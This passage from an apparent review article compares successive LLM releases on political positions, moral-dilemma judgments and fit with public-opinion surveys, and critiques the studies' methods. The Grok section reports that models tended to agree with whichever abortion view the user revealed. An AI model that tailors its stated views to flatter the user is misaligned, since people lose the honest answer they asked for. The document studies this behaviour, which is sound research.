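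The individual positions fit this description only loosely. Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google's oldest model in the comparison, was the most left-liberal of all the models, with an economic score of −6.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored −1.9 and Gemini 1.5 Flash −2.3, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −5.1. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 2.1 was central, Claude 3 Haiku was on the left, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet was central again. This looks more like movement back and forth than a trend. The comparison also mixes models of different sizes, because Haiku and Flash are the companies' smaller, cheaper models.

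GPT-5 mini's position seems to conflict with the finding that OpenAI's newer models lean less to the left, but GPT-5 mini is a small model, and GPT-5.2 is later and larger. OpenAI may have changed its post-training in between, the small model may differ from full-sized GPT-5 models, or the two studies may have worded their prompts differently. The published positions are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The studies do agree on the range of positions, since *POW* also found that OpenAI's later models express a wider range than its earlier ones.

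*Large Means Left* (2025) found a smaller shift in the same direction. It used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website where voters respond to policy statements and see how far they agree with each party. On average, newer models scored 3 percentage points higher on the study's measure of left-leaning bias. Model size had a larger effect, with larger models consistently further left than smaller ones. Translating the statements from German into English also changed the scores by more than a newer release did, though not always in the same direction. A comparison between releases could therefore easily miss or reverse a 3-point shift if the wording also changed.

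### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

All these studies give a model one position, or one per role. Timoneda's comparison of two releases of Grok, xAI's assistant, shows how much such a position can leave out. It covers only abortion. A scripted user reveals a view on abortion over seven turns of small talk, asks "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer. The user has one of five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each release had 50 conversations per identity, with three answers in each, for a total of 750 answers. Grok 3's answers date from February 2026 and Grok 4.3's from July.

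GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, placed it on a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. Scoring refusals at the midpoint, as many audits do, gives averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. The results for each kind of user look very different, even though these averages make the two releases look almost equally centrist.

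| User | Grok 3, share answered | Grok 3, mean position | Grok 4.3, share answered | Grok 4.3, mean position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, whichever side the user was on. Grok 4.3 still agrees with strongly conservative users but gives strongly liberal users answers close to the middle. It also answers conservatives much more often than Grok 3 did.

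Timoneda concludes that Grok 4.3 leans significantly more conservative than the earlier release, but this holds only on average. Moderate liberals got the same average answer from both releases, and moderate conservatives got a less restrictive one from Grok 4.3. The change comes almost entirely from Grok's answers to strong liberals.

In the counts behind the table, the average among answers that took a position fell from 5.74 for Grok 3 to 3.58 for Grok 4.3. If Grok 4.3 had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been 4.45. About 1.3 points of the drop therefore come from different answers to the same kinds of users, and about 0.9 from a larger share of those answers going to conservatives. The reverse calculation, with Grok 3's answers and Grok 4.3's mix of users, isn't possible because Grok 3 never took a position with an undecided user.

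An ordinary questionnaire, which asks each question once, would not show most of this. Grok 3 took a position in only three of its 250 first answers, compared with 33 of 250 for Grok 4.3. Of the 100 positions Grok 3 took in total, 84 came after the user had pressed a second time.

The difference between releases for strongly liberal users is nearly five points and rests on 34 and 44 answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For strongly conservative users, there are only two positions from Grok 3, far too few to compare content, though the share answered clearly rose. Timoneda preregistered the main study, fixing its questions, scoring and main analyses in public before collecting the data. The February conversations predate that registration and were not part of it, so the comparison between releases lacks this protection against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The February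 archive also has no conversations in which the user reveals nothing, so it cannot show Grok 3's default.

Timoneda says the data can't show whether xAI intended the change. Its direction does match the company's stated aims, since xAI's leaders have presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants. Timoneda also cites earlier work in which Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved right by 2025. Newer writing about abortion could change what a model tells everyone, but it is hard to see why it would stop the model from agreeing with strong liberals while it continued to agree with strong conservatives. Earlier research that Timoneda summarizes attributes models' tendency to agree with users to training on human preferences, which is part of post-training. Revised post-training is therefore the more plausible explanation, but without the base models it remains a guess.

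### Directions and sizes side by side

Because the studies use different scales, the sizes below can't be compared directly. The second figure for Grok leaves out refusals.

| Study | Releases | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Nine pairs of opposite assertions | Same answers on eight pairs |
| *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Political Compass Test | Negligibly less left-libertarian |
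| Faulborn and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Reactions to political statements | From strongly biased to near the center |
| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Position statements, several prompts | Less left-leaning |
| *POW* | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash | Economic axis | −6.6, then −1.9, then −5.1 |
| *Large Means Left* | Older and newer models | Wahl-O-Mat | 3 percentage points further left |
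| Timoneda | Grok 3, Grok 4.3 | Abortion, 0 to 10 | 5.10 to 4.72, or 5.74 to 3.58 |

The three studies that compare only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found changes ranging from almost none to large. Models from different companies did not move in a common direction. OpenAI's main models seem to have moved towards the center, Gemini moved one way and then the other, and Grok became more conservative on abortion. If new text were the main cause, models from the same period would probably have moved roughly together, because their developers all draw heavily on the public web. The lack of a common direction is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the studies asked about different subjects and each developer filters the web differently.

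Some political tests grade how a model replies instead of asking for its position. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes one that uses about 500 political prompts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares how consistent a model's tone and helpfulness are across pairs of politically opposed prompts. Its scores don't measure left-right position, but they cover more successive releases than the other studies do. They show that the choice of releases can also create or hide a trend. GPT-4 scored 40.8 percent, GPT-4o 40.4, GPT-5 64.7, GPT-5.1 52.1, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2. A comparison of only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which are three of the four models Aksoy and colleagues compared, would miss the rise of more than 20 points and the fall that reversed most of it.

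Grok's scores varied as much, with 54.4 percent for Grok 3, 50.5 for Grok 4, 67.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 60.1 for Grok 4.2 and 48.4 for Grok 4.3. At least three releases therefore came between the two that Timoneda compared, and the change in how Grok treats liberal users could have come with any of them, or in several steps. Claude's Opus models improved more steadily, from 36.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 44.4 for Opus 4.1 and 51.8 for Opus 4.7.

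### Why these comparisons cannot name the cause

A careful questionnaire study that puts the same prompts to dated snapshots can show that two releases differ, but not whether the pretraining data, the post-training or the size of the model is responsible. OpenAI could have changed all three in the roughly three years between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2.

Some studies nevertheless propose a cause. *POW* interprets its results as a shift in the providers' policy over time, but a change in the training text could produce the same positions. Brookings suspected in 2023 that human feedback during post-training contributed more to ChatGPT's bias than the training text did. The suspicion was reasonable, but the test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not show whether it was right.

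Studies also disagree about how much size matters. *Large Means Left* found that size had the strongest effect of any factor it examined, while Faulborn and colleagues found little effect among open models tuned to follow instructions. Size may affect the ability to play roles more than the default position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights covered between 14 and 35 percent of the Political Compass, and models with 70 billion or more covered up to 49 percent. GPT-4's greater skill at playing political roles could therefore come from size alone, without any change in how OpenAI handles politics.

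*Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how much political wording in a prompt changes a model's answers. Only one pair of releases in the study was equal in size, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, so comparing them rules out size as the cause of any difference. Gemma 3's answers changed more than Gemma 2's when the prompt included a biography that revealed the user's ideology, and somewhat more when the prompt contained a slanted premise and the model answered in free text. Contested terms in multiple-choice questions affected Gemma 3 no more than Gemma 2. The researchers could not tell whether post-training or some other stage was responsible, and they suggest comparing successive saved copies of one model during its training instead.

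Aksoy and colleagues have published their prompts and all the outputs, so anyone can check, statement by statement, whether the drift is concentrated on subjects where public writing changed. Such a pattern would at best suggest that new data caused the drift, because a developer may also revise its rules on subjects that have been in the news.

Such a reanalysis is possible only if someone saved the answers. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because the February conversations had been saved. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, notes that researchers who want to study how past answers affected voting, for example, usually can't recover those answers. It recommends questioning the models daily or weekly. *Changing Tunes* is an example of such tracking, with questions based on actual changes in regulation.

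## Moral judgments compared across model generations

Moral tests ask a model to judge an act or choose between two, rather than take a position on policy. A new release's average score on these tests may change because it reverses its predecessor's verdicts, gives the same verdicts more consistently, or understands cases that its predecessor misread. Only a reversed verdict is a change of stance in the ordinary sense.

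### Ratings of moral violations

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 models from six developers, including OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus to 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, and several versions of Llama and Grok. The models rated the acts in 116 one-sentence vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Most of the vignettes describe a violation of one of six "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty). In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from an earlier study.

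Models and people ranked the foundations in roughly the same order. But on average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more mildly. The largest gap was on loyalty. In moral foundations theory this is a liberal pattern, because American liberals give most weight to care and fairness while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

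The gap between models' moral judgments and the human average seems to grow with newer models. Kirgis found that the more recent and capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human average than earlier and smaller ones, mainly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to the average. He bases this on a two-dimensional map that reduces each model's ratings to a single point, which shows the direction of a change better than its size. He also doesn't separate the effect of a model being newer from the effect of it being larger.

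The scoring may have exaggerated part of the trend. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers per vignette. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added up the results. The printed formula doesn't rescale these three probabilities to sum to one. If a model gives the ratings 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, its average rating is 2.0, but the formula gives 1.6. A later release that always answers 2 would score 2.0 and look stricter, although only its certainty has changed. This could inflate a rise in the care ratings, but it can't explain a fall in the loyalty ratings.

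Kirgis notes that models from the same developer cluster together, which would fit with post-training causing the differences, but he says he can't tell where in training they arise. He also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, a model could become more tolerant of disloyalty even if no one at the company made a decision about loyalty.

The ranking of the foundations appears to have persisted in newer models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models generally rated fairness and harm above loyalty, authority and purity. The study doesn't compare generations, and its scores can't simply extend Kirgis's series, since he cites earlier work in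 which models responded inconsistently to the questionnaire and the vignettes. The models gave no valid answer to 27 percent of the loyalty items and 22 percent of the purity items. Across the study's seven questionnaires, GPT-5.4 gave no valid answer to 10.9 percent of items and GPT-5.4 mini to 4.7 percent, so two models' averages may not cover the same questions.

### More certain of the same verdict

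Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, killing the leader of a gang is the only way to save hostages. They asked each model about each dilemma 60 times, using three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repeats of each combination, to estimate the probability that the model would break the rule.

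Newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to follow the rules more than older ones. In the Llama and Qwen families, newer and larger models also had more polarized distributions, with most probabilities near 0 or 1. This means they gave the same answer to most dilemmas nearly every time, but that answer was not necessarily extreme or different from the older model's usual answer.

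A formula from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, helps to separate certainty from stance. Without a term for the effect of the question's wording, it is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ/s))

where p is the probability of choosing to break the rule for the greater good. The stance θ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model favors breaking the rule. The value of s describes how gradually the choice changes with the stance. When s is small, even a slight preference produces the same answer almost every time.

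The next table applies the formula to an invented old release and three possible successors. The old release has a stance of 0.2 on the first dilemma and −0.2 on the others, and its s is 0.5. s falls to 0.07 in the more certain successor, and every stance falls by 0.4 in the one that moved toward the rules.

| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Dilemma 4 | Average | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
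| Old release | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | |
| Same stances, more certain | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Stances moved toward the rules | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Stances on dilemmas 1 and 2 swapped | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2 |

The average falls by almost the same amount whether the model becomes more certain or moves toward the rules. Greater certainty lowers it here because the old release already favored the rule in most dilemmas. If the old release had been evenly split, with two probabilities of 0.60 and two of 0.40, greater certainty would have left the average at 0.50. When two stances swap, the average stays the same even though half the verdicts have changed.

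Greater certainty alone could explain the finding that newer models follow rules more closely, because 19 of the 22 models already favored the rule in the typical dilemma. To find out whether verdicts changed, one would have to compare an old and a new release on each dilemma and count the reversals.

Sauter and Schirmer measure indecision by "boundary mass", the share of dilemmas in which a model's probability of choosing one of the two options lies within a set distance of 0.5. They enter 0.5 whenever a model never gives a valid answer to one form of a question. Llama 2 7B, their main example of an indecisive older model, refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the others, so some of its apparent indecision may be refusal. A model that always picks the first option also counts as indecisive, because its score is 0.5 once the two orders are averaged.

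Either new data or new post-training could have caused the greater certainty. According to the study, Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, while the number of post-training examples rose from over 1 million to over 10 million. Sauter and Schirmer think preference optimization probably made the OpenAI and Anthropic models so decisive, because it penalizes noncommittal answers. They have some evidence that post-training can have this effect. Of the three models they tested that were built on Mistral 7B, Zephyr and OpenHermes had fewer probabilities near 0.5 than Mistral's own assistant.

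The researchers rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, vividly describe the victims' suffering, or make the victims the user's own family. Most of these changes made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the original dilemmas, with probabilities rarely near 0.5, yet they often reversed their verdicts when the benefits or the suffering became explicit. Newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive to such changes than older ones, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were less sensitive.

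The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. For 60 percent of these, the share of people who would break the rule was between 30 and 70 percent. Claude 3 Haiku's probabilities fell in that range for half of the dilemmas, but those of the Claude 4.5 and GPT models did so for at most a fifth. The researchers call the newer models overconfident. This comparison is a little unfair, because people can be evenly split even when each of them is quite sure of their answer. The newer models don't reproduce human disagreement, but they may not be more certain than individual people are.

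### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, first gave such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) covers 52 models, many of them successive versions from the same family.

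Each scenario offers two outcomes, and the model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The people and animals at risk vary in nine respects, such as their number, age and whether they are crossing legally. For each, the researchers estimate how much it changes the chance of being spared, averaged over everything else. People's value for gender is 0.1, for example, so women's chance of being spared is about 10 percentage points higher than men's. The distance between a model and the public is

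D = √[(a₁ − h₁)² + … + (a₉ − h₉)²]

where a₁ to a₉ are the model's values and h₁ to h₉ are people's. A distance of 0 would mean identical average preferences.

| Models, oldest to newest | Distance from human choices |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro preview, later 1.5 Pro versions | 0.9, 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
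| Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Gemma 2B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Gemma 2 2B | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |

Updates did not consistently bring models closer to human choices. The distance from human choices was 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4's snapshots and slightly larger, 0.9 to 1.0, for the newer GPT-4o models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to human choices than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further from them than Claude 3 Haiku.

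As with the alignment score, a model's distance from the human value can stay stable even when its preferences change a lot. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 strongly favored people who were obeying the law (0.7), while later snapshots under the same model name showed almost no preference (about 0). The human value is between 0.3 and 0.4, so the earlier and later snapshots are about equally far from it, on opposite sides.

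The clearest reversal is in Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its first two versions strongly favored passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), and the next favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). Every Gemini version preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, so the earlier Flash models had probably not just confused the two cases. Public writing about car accidents is unlikely to have reversed between these versions. Revised post-training is a more likely explanation, though Google may also have changed the mix of pretraining text.

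Other differences may arise because a model favors one side more consistently than people do. GPT-4's preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups both exceeded 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. The human figure is an average over people who disagree, so a model that sides with the majority more often can end up further from that average.

A model's size predicts how far its moral judgments are from people's better than its release date does. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced this distance by about 21 percent. After accounting for size and model family, release date had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.76). However, 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, so the analysis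 could have missed a slow trend over time. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, especially when they were small. According to the fitted equation, reasoning reduces the distance by about 20 percent for a model with 10 billion weights, and the benefit disappears at roughly 550 billion.

These results seem to contradict Kirgis's, in which the more capable models were further from people. He used a sample of Americans, while the Moral Machine drew participants from many countries, but the difference in what the tests demand may matter more. A Moral Machine scenario requires the model to keep track of two groups and several characteristics, so a weak model can differ from people because it confuses the details. Kirgis's one-sentence vignettes are easy to understand, so a gap there more probably reflects how the model weighs the violation. If so, greater capability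 could bring models closer to people on the Moral Machine even while their values move away from people's on the vignettes.

### Reactions to the form of the question

Newer generations can also differ from older ones in how the form of a question affects their answers. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and one of the GPT-5.6 models. Huang used opposite forms of the questions, as the Brookings test did, asking whether the model approved of an action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it.

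With its reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward "no" and toward the option printed last, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5 had a slight bias in the opposite direction. If researchers only asked both models whether they approve of an action, they would probably find that Sonnet 5 approves more often, even if the two models agree about every dilemma.

Huang avoids this problem by having models rate how acceptable each action is and subtracting the rating of the alternative. The spread across versions of the rating question was 0.10 to 0.21, far below the largest yes-or-no biases. Those biases did not follow release date or model size. Most models ranked the dilemmas similarly by the difference in ratings, although Gemini 3 Flash had a distinctly different order. When models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results correlated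 well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

Reasoning settings may also differ between releases, but this is a smaller problem. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the majority verdict of three answers given with reasoning off to the majority verdict of three given with it on. The verdict changed in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. The ethical framework named as justification changed more often than the verdict.

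### How to check comprehension

Llama 3.1 8B tends to spare the smaller group in Moral Machine dilemmas, while Llama 3 8B does not. Because the models are prompted only for a choice, their answers don't show whether the newer model has a strange preference or has misread the scenario. A researcher could check comprehension by asking questions with definite answers, such as how many people die if the car swerves, who is crossing illegally, or which action breaks a promise. Asking them in a separate conversation would keep them from influencing the verdict. The researcher could then compare the releases on the dilemmas where both answered these questions correctly.

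Suppose two releases give different verdicts on 20 of 100 dilemmas, and the old release misread 25 of the dilemmas while the new one read them all correctly. If 16 of the 20 changes are among the misread dilemmas, only 4 of the other 75 verdicts changed, or about 5 percent. For many models, that would be within the noise floor, and better comprehension would be the most plausible explanation for the overall difference. If the changes were spread evenly, 15 would be among the 75 dilemmas that both releases understood, and misreading could not explain those 15.

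To measure certainty, a researcher would repeat each dilemma with the options in both orders and collect graded ratings. If the newer release has only become more certain, it should give the same majority verdicts and similar ratings as the older one, but its probability of choosing each option should be closer to 0 or 1. If the verdict reversed on a case that both releases understood, and the ratings shifted in the same direction, that would be good evidence of a changed stance.

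A model may answer the factual questions correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on those facts. The researcher should therefore also change a fact that ought to matter, such as the number of people at risk from five to one, and check whether the verdict changes. Even then, the misread dilemmas may also be the morally hardest ones, where verdicts would have changed between versions anyway.

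Newer models may also have been trained on the test dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer note that every model in their study except Llama 2 has a knowledge cutoff later than the publication of the dilemmas they adapted. They found no sign that these dilemmas had been widely discussed online, but famous cases such as the trolley problem appear throughout the web, often with arguments for a particular answer. A new model could therefore give a firmer answer because its pretraining data included new text about the case, even if public morality had not changed. Testing models on newly written dilemmas with the same structure would help to detect this effect.

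## Model answers set against public opinion from different years

If a model learns its stances from recent writing, its answers should resemble recent public opinion more than older opinion, and they should change between releases as public opinion changes. Researchers can check both using surveys that have repeated the same questions for decades. Resemblance to recent opinion is weak evidence, because a model's answers can resemble it even if they don't change when public opinion does.

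### Three waves of the World Values Survey

Liu and colleagues compared models with the public in wave 5 of the World Values Survey (2005–2009), wave 6 (2010–2014) and wave 7 (2017–2022), using the 75 opinion questions shared by all three. Including wave 4 would have reduced the shared questions to 48. They excluded questions that have a correct answer and questions that only a person can answer, such as those about the respondent's last 12 months. They started with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and used the alignment score to compare each model's stated percentages with each country's answers.

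The models matched most countries rather poorly, so for the comparison over time the researchers kept only the countries that a model matched about as well as the average person does. They kept country c if

|A_model(c) − A_average(c)| < 0.02

where A_model(c) is the model's alignment score with the country, and A_average(c) is the score that the average human answers get with the same country. According to the appendix of Liu and colleagues, both scores come from wave 7. Three models had fewer than five such countries and dropped out. GPT-5 kept Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. DeepSeek-R1 kept Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States.

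GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched wave 7 best. Their scores also varied least between countries in that wave, which the researchers interpret as better coverage of recent opinion.

### Choosing countries by the latest wave

Choosing the countries by their wave 7 scores gives wave 7 an advantage. The next table shows this for six invented countries, assuming the average human answers score 0.88 with each country.

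| | Model's score, wave 5 | Model's score, wave 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Country B | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Country C | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Country D | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Country E | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Country F | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average of all six | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average of C, D and E, chosen by wave 7 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Average of A, B and C, chosen by wave 5 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Across all six countries, the model matches both waves equally well. Applying the 0.02 rule to wave 7 keeps only countries C, D and E, and the model then seems to match recent opinion better. If the rule is applied to wave 5 instead, the model seems to match older opinion better.

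The published scores suggest that the real filter worked this way. GPT-5's average score across all countries in wave 7 was 0.86, while its scores for Argentina, Uruguay, Japan and South Korea, four of the six countries kept, were between 0.87 and 0.89. It is harder to say how much this affects the result. Each country's figures rest on more than 1,000 respondents, so sampling error probably contributes little. But the filter is also more likely to keep countries whose opinions really moved towards the model's answers after 2005 than countries whose opinions moved away, and that effect could be larger. The filter may also explain some of the smaller variation in wave 7, since it removes countries with unusual scores in that wave only. Repeating the analysis with every country that took part in all three waves would settle the matter, as would choosing the countries by their wave 5 scores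 and checking whether wave 7 still scores highest.

### Recent annotators or more recent text

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the better match with wave 7. The first is post-training, where the people whose feedback developers use are mostly contemporaries, so they reward answers that fit recent opinion. The second is pretraining data, because mobile internet and social media have made far more text available from recent years than from earlier periods. The study can't separate these explanations because it tested no base models. If pretraining data is responsible, base models should already match wave 7 best.

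The researchers treat the smaller variation between countries in wave 7 as further evidence of annotators' influence. Their reasoning is unclear, since a larger supply of recent text or the filter could have the same effect.

The prompt makes training text a likelier explanation than annotators' preferences, at least for this measure. The study instructed the models to base their percentages on their understanding of "how humans may respond", so it measured their estimates of other people's opinions. Annotators' preferences can change what a model says about abortion, but they have less influence on whether it estimates that 30 or 50 percent of people would agree. The model mostly has to learn that from text about people and their opinions, perhaps including published results of the survey itself.

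The study also can't show whether newer models match more recent opinion than older ones do. All eight models came out in 2023 or later, after wave 7 had ended, so even if models do follow opinion, they would all be expected to match the same wave best.

### How a fixed stance can match recent opinion

The General Social Survey shows why a better match with recent opinion doesn't mean that a model follows opinion. The research organization NORC at the University of Chicago has run the survey since 1972. One question is whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. The table below gives the share of Americans who chose "not wrong at all". The values up to 2022 are calculated from NORC's answer counts as listed in *homosex*, without survey weights. The 2024 value comes from NORC's data file via *Can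 Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026).

The last two columns show how well two invented models match public opinion in each year. One model gives this answer 90 percent of the time and the other 55 percent. If the other three options count as one, the alignment score is 1 minus the difference between the model's share and the public's.

| Year | Public, "not wrong at all" | Score of a model at 90% | Score of a model at 55% |
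|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 11% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1990 | 13% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 2000 | 29% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 2010 | 42% | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 2018 | 57% | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 2021 | 62% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 61% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 2024 | 55% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The model at 90 percent never changes and is more liberal than the public in every year, but its score rises from 0.21 to 0.72 by 2021 because the public moved towards it. A study that ended in 2021 would report that it matches contemporary opinion best. The same could be true of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 if they are more liberal than the public in all three waves and opinion in the selected countries liberalized on many of the 75 questions.

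The difference appears after 2021, when the public became less accepting. This made the score of the model at 90 percent fall again, and the model now matches public opinion from 2021 better than opinion from 2024. The World Values Survey comparison was unlikely to detect such a reversal because wave 7 ended in 2022.

A model's position in a single year also isn't enough to show whether models follow public opinion. The model at 55 percent matches 2024 exactly, but it matches 2018 almost as well, because acceptance passed through that level as it rose. A model with outdated opinions could therefore seem current. Testing whether models follow opinion requires comparing an older release with a newer one to see whether the answer moved in the same direction as the public's.

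### From interviews to web questionnaires

This test is useful only if the reversal is real, but NORC changed how it collects answers at about the same time. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the survey used face-to-face interviews from 1972 to 2018 and moved to a web questionnaire in 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2022 and 2024, people could answer in person, on the web, or by phone if necessary. NORC asks anyone who reports results from these three years to warn readers that differences from earlier years may come partly from the new methods.

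People may answer a sensitive question more candidly on a screen than in front of an interviewer, and a web survey reaches somewhat different people. The new method also affected how many people said they didn't know when asked about same-sex relations. The share was 3.6 percent of those asked in 2018, 0.3 percent in 2021 and 2.5 percent in 2022.

*Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that NORC built into the 2022 survey. NORC randomly assigned households to be offered either an interview or a web questionnaire first, then offered the other method to people who hadn't responded. In the web-first group, it made this second offer to only a sample of them. Overall, 46 percent of respondents answered on the web and 44 percent in person.

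The researchers compared the two groups on 177 attitude questions. When they counted only people who had responded to the first method offered, 30 percent of the answer shares differed significantly between the groups, some by more than ten percentage points. When they added those who responded to the follow-up, fewer than 4 percent differed significantly, about what one would expect by chance. So the method affects the results, but a survey that combines both methods gives about the same answers whichever comes first. The experiment doesn't show that the combined survey gives the same answers as the old one, in which nearly everyone was interviewed, so a comparison between 2018 and 2024 is less reliable than one between 2022 and 2024.

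The reversal falls almost entirely between 2022 and 2024, which used the same method. *modesequence*, which lists the number of respondents by assigned method, shows that 57 percent were in the web-first group in 2022 and 54 percent in 2024. About 2,250 people answered the question on same-sex relations in 2022, and probably a similar number in 2024, so a fall of six points is unlikely to be due to chance.

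Ghenis suggests that acceptance may have fallen since 2021 partly because people answer more candidly on the web. But acceptance was the highest in the series in 2021, when the survey relied on the web more than it did in later years. If candor on the web lowered acceptance much, it should have done so that year too.

A separate poll by Gallup also shows the reversal. Its interviewers read aloud a question about whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share of people who said they are was 69 percent in 2021, 71 percent in 2022, and 64 percent in both 2023 and 2024 (Gallup, 2024). It has stayed at about that level since (Gallup, 2026). The fall is therefore probably real, though its size depends on the survey.

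### Questions on which opinion reversed or stalled

Opinion did not move in the same direction on every subject, which makes a better test possible. Ghenis used the General Social Survey to calculate the following shares of respondents who gave the answer he classifies as liberal.

| Answer | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 57% | 62% | 61% | 55% |
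| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 62% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| Too little public spending on racial issues | 56% | 52% | 56% | 51% |
| Abortion should be available for any reason | 50% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Favors requiring gun permits | 72% | 67% | 71% | 70% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 37% | 44% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose a developer has one release with training text up to 2022 and another with text up to 2025. If the models' stances follow public opinion, the newer release should be less accepting of same-sex relations and less favorable to spending on racial issues, while its answers on gun permits and the death penalty should stay about the same. If both releases share a stance that is more liberal than the public's, their answers should not differ on any of these questions. If the developer revised the post-training to make the model more centrist, the newer release's answers will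 probably also change on gun permits and the death penalty, even though public opinion on those issues stayed about the same.

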